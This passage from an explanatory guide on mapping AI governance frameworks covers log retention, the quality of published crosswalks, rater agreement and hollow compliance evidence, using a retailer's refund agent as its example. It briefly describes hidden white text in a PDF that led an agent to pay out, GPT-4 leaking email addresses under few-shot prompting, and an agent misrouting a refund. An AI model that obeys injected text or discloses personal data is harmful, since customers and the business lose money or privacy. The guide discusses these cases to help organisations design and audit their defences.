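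The first difference is how long logs must be kept. The AI Act's six-month minimum will apply to logs from the ranking tool but not to those from the refund agent. If the retailer stores both on one server and deletes everything after 90 days, it will break the Act's rule for the ranking tool once the duty applies. Data protection law may require the retailer to delete personal data sooner than the longest period any framework requires, so the retailer can't solve this by keeping everything for that long. It could instead set a separate period for each part of the entry. It might keep amounts, decisions and version numbers for two years, and the text of emails for six months.

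Measuring drift and investigating an attack also require different content in the log. One with only the date and topic of each email would be enough to measure drift but almost useless to an investigator, who needs the original PDF because a summary may leave out the white text that caused the payment.

Different audiences may see different parts of the record. The model's provider may need the prompt and the faulty reply, but usually not the customer's address. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how auditors write each finding once, in a fixed format, and produce the client's report, the regulator's submission and the public summary from it. This would also suit logs. The retailer could likewise produce several views of a refund, all with the same case number.

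Broad crosswalks hide these differences. Dhiman puts logging in a domain for transparency, documentation and records, where the entry for ISO/IEC 42001 is "documented information" and the Statement of Applicability. That statement lists the controls an organisation has chosen to apply and does not record individual refunds. This grouping helps a team decide who should handle records, but it cannot show that the two documents are interchangeable.

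### How reliable published crosswalks are

A retailer can save time by starting from an existing crosswalk, but being listed on a well-known site does not guarantee a crosswalk's quality. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks submitted by users of the AI Risk Management Framework. Microsoft provided the one for ISO/IEC 42001, so the pairing of MEASURE 2.4 with clause 9.1 is Microsoft's interpretation, not an official NIST ruling. NIST requires crosswalks to reflect the AI Risk Management Framework accurately and excludes advertisements, but its conditions do not include accuracy about the other document. A listing also does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

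Microsoft's crosswalk also leaves out how the paired items relate. The version NIST publishes pairs GOVERN 1.6, which covers keeping an inventory of AI systems, with five entries on resources, including human resources. A list of staff may help an organization run an AI system, but it doesn't show which AI systems the organization has.

Some crosswalks are even coarser. INCITS, a US standards organisation, supplied two in August 2025, and NIST (2025) published both. The one for impact assessment matches whole categories of the framework to clauses of a draft standard. The other, for ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, matches whole functions, and the clause on understanding the organisation appears under both govern and map. These tables can direct a reader to relevant text, but they are too general to show that a particular log or test meets both documents. *Building the ethical AI framework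 of the future* (2026) acknowledges the same limit, describing its own crosswalk as illustrative and aligning controls by purpose rather than article by article.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues map their list of AI risks to 18 frameworks and grade each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. Their published entry on discrimination has ten matches, nine close and one broad. They avoid calling a harm and a control equivalent, because a discriminatory outcome is a different kind of thing from a requirement to assess impacts. The researchers describe the matches as tentative, and auditors at their own company review them by hand.

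The most ambitious of these efforts is probably by Butt and colleagues, who merged 154 obligations from the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework into 12 controls. They estimate that a transport system with vehicle, roadside and cloud components would need 20 documents instead of 37, or 46% fewer. The figure of 37 comes from their own list of what separate programmes would produce. With a shorter list of 33 documents, the reduction falls to 39%, and with a longer one of 41 it rises to 51%. They found that merging the obligations into eight controls would leave most of their structural measures unchanged, so those measures cannot show that 12 is the right number.

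Their software traced all 154 obligations to a control and back, for a traceability score of 100%. But the software checks links within its own database, not against the text of the standards. Butt and colleagues count nine control areas in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, yet their catalogue cites at least twelve, with numbers up to A.18. It also places A.4 under risk assessment, while AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists A.4 as resources for AI systems. Many of the ISO references therefore seem wrong despite the perfect score. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which maps its controls to 17 frameworks, handles this better by marking its ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers as unverified because the standard is behind a paywall.

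Few crosswalks seem to have been tested for whether two people working independently would match the same requirements. Butt and colleagues plan such a test. *AppSec Core* (2026), a model of software security tasks, also lacks one, but it reports a different check on 138 pairs of matched items. Matched items shared a primary objective 42.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% after shuffling. The matches are clearly better than chance, but most pairs had different primary objectives.

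Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between raters. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two of the retailer's employees separately mark the relation for 40 pairs and agree on 32, or 80%. If they would agree on half by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports this kind of measurement for the strength of controls rather than for a crosswalk. Two assessors scored 30 cases from 0 to 3. Kappa was 0.58 when the penalty for disagreement grew in proportion to the gap between scores, and 0.73 when it grew with the square of the gap, which is more lenient on small differences. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 30 cases. The assessors tended to disagree where a document described a control but did not show that anything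 enforced it. The retailer is likely to have the same problem in its own register.

Comparisons of frameworks have also found large gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to AI agents. OWASP's agentic security work had the highest coverage at 65.3%, followed by 52.8% for ATLAS and 48.7% for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. These percentages include moderate, indirect guidance. OWASP's work had direct and specific mitigations for only about 28 of the threats (14.5%). A retailer that follows the best-scoring framework would still have to design many defences itself.

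Other gaps are procedural. Butt and colleagues could not use technical controls to cover obligations such as internal audits, management reviews and registration under the AI Act.

### Signs of a hollow mapping

A mapping is hollow if the requirement and the control match on paper but no evidence shows that the control works as required. A common sign is a policy or certificate offered as proof that a control works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the software company SolarWinds, which held an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, both based on audits of security controls, while attackers had compromised its software build system. If the retailer's register cites the refund policy as evidence that tool calls are inspected, a reviewer should ask for last week's refusals and the result of a forbidden test payment.

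Another sign is a test result that does not specify the attacker. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate the problem with published results for an early version of GPT-4. When testers put email addresses into the model's context and asked for them, the model disclosed none. It disclosed them in 51% of trials when given one example of a model disclosing such data, and in 84% when given three. A supplier could truthfully report the first result as "no leakage", and the 45% average across the three tests would hide how easily a slightly more determined attacker succeeds.

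Alerts can also be weak evidence. Suppose the register cites last quarter's 12 drift alerts as evidence of monitoring. They show that the software works, but not that anybody acted. The reviewer can pick three alerts and ask who read each one, when, and what that person decided. "No action needed" is an acceptable answer if somebody recorded the reason.

A product credited with covering a whole layer or framework needs the closest checking. In March 2026 EnforceAuth announced that its authorisation software covered all four layers of AI trust, risk and security management. Authorisation means deciding whether a person or program may take a particular action. EnforceAuth argues that a well-behaved agent can still read data or make payments it has no right to. That is a sound reason to buy authorisation software, but authorisation alone does not cover everything in the four layers.

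| Layer | What EnforceAuth offers | What a buyer should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Policies written as code, and a record of every authorisation decision | An inventory that includes AI inside purchased software, and evaluation results for each system |
| Runtime inspection and enforcement | A policy check on each agent action in under 50 milliseconds | The share of forbidden actions it stops and of permitted ones it wrongly blocks, with the attacker and workload stated |
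| Information governance | Limits on the rows and columns of data an agent can read | Who classifies the data, and a test with a planted confidential record |
| Traditional protection | Connections to identity systems such as Okta and Microsoft Entra ID | A list of the network, device and cloud protections the buyer must get elsewhere |

The announcement gives no error rates. Gomstyn and Jonker list four features that Gartner requires of a product in this market, and the announcement covers only runtime enforcement, not an AI catalogue, data mapping or continuous evaluation. The product may still have the other three, so the buyer should ask for a demonstration.

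The buyer could test the software on two cases involving the refund agent. In the first, the agent requests an $89 refund on an $89 order but sends it to a stranger's card. The software can stop this only if its policy compares the card with the order record. In the second, the agent tells a customer that a damaged charger is safe to use, which an authorisation check alone would not catch. If the software fails the second case, the retailer can still list the software in the register as a control on payments and data access, and leave the row for checking replies empty until it has a control for that.
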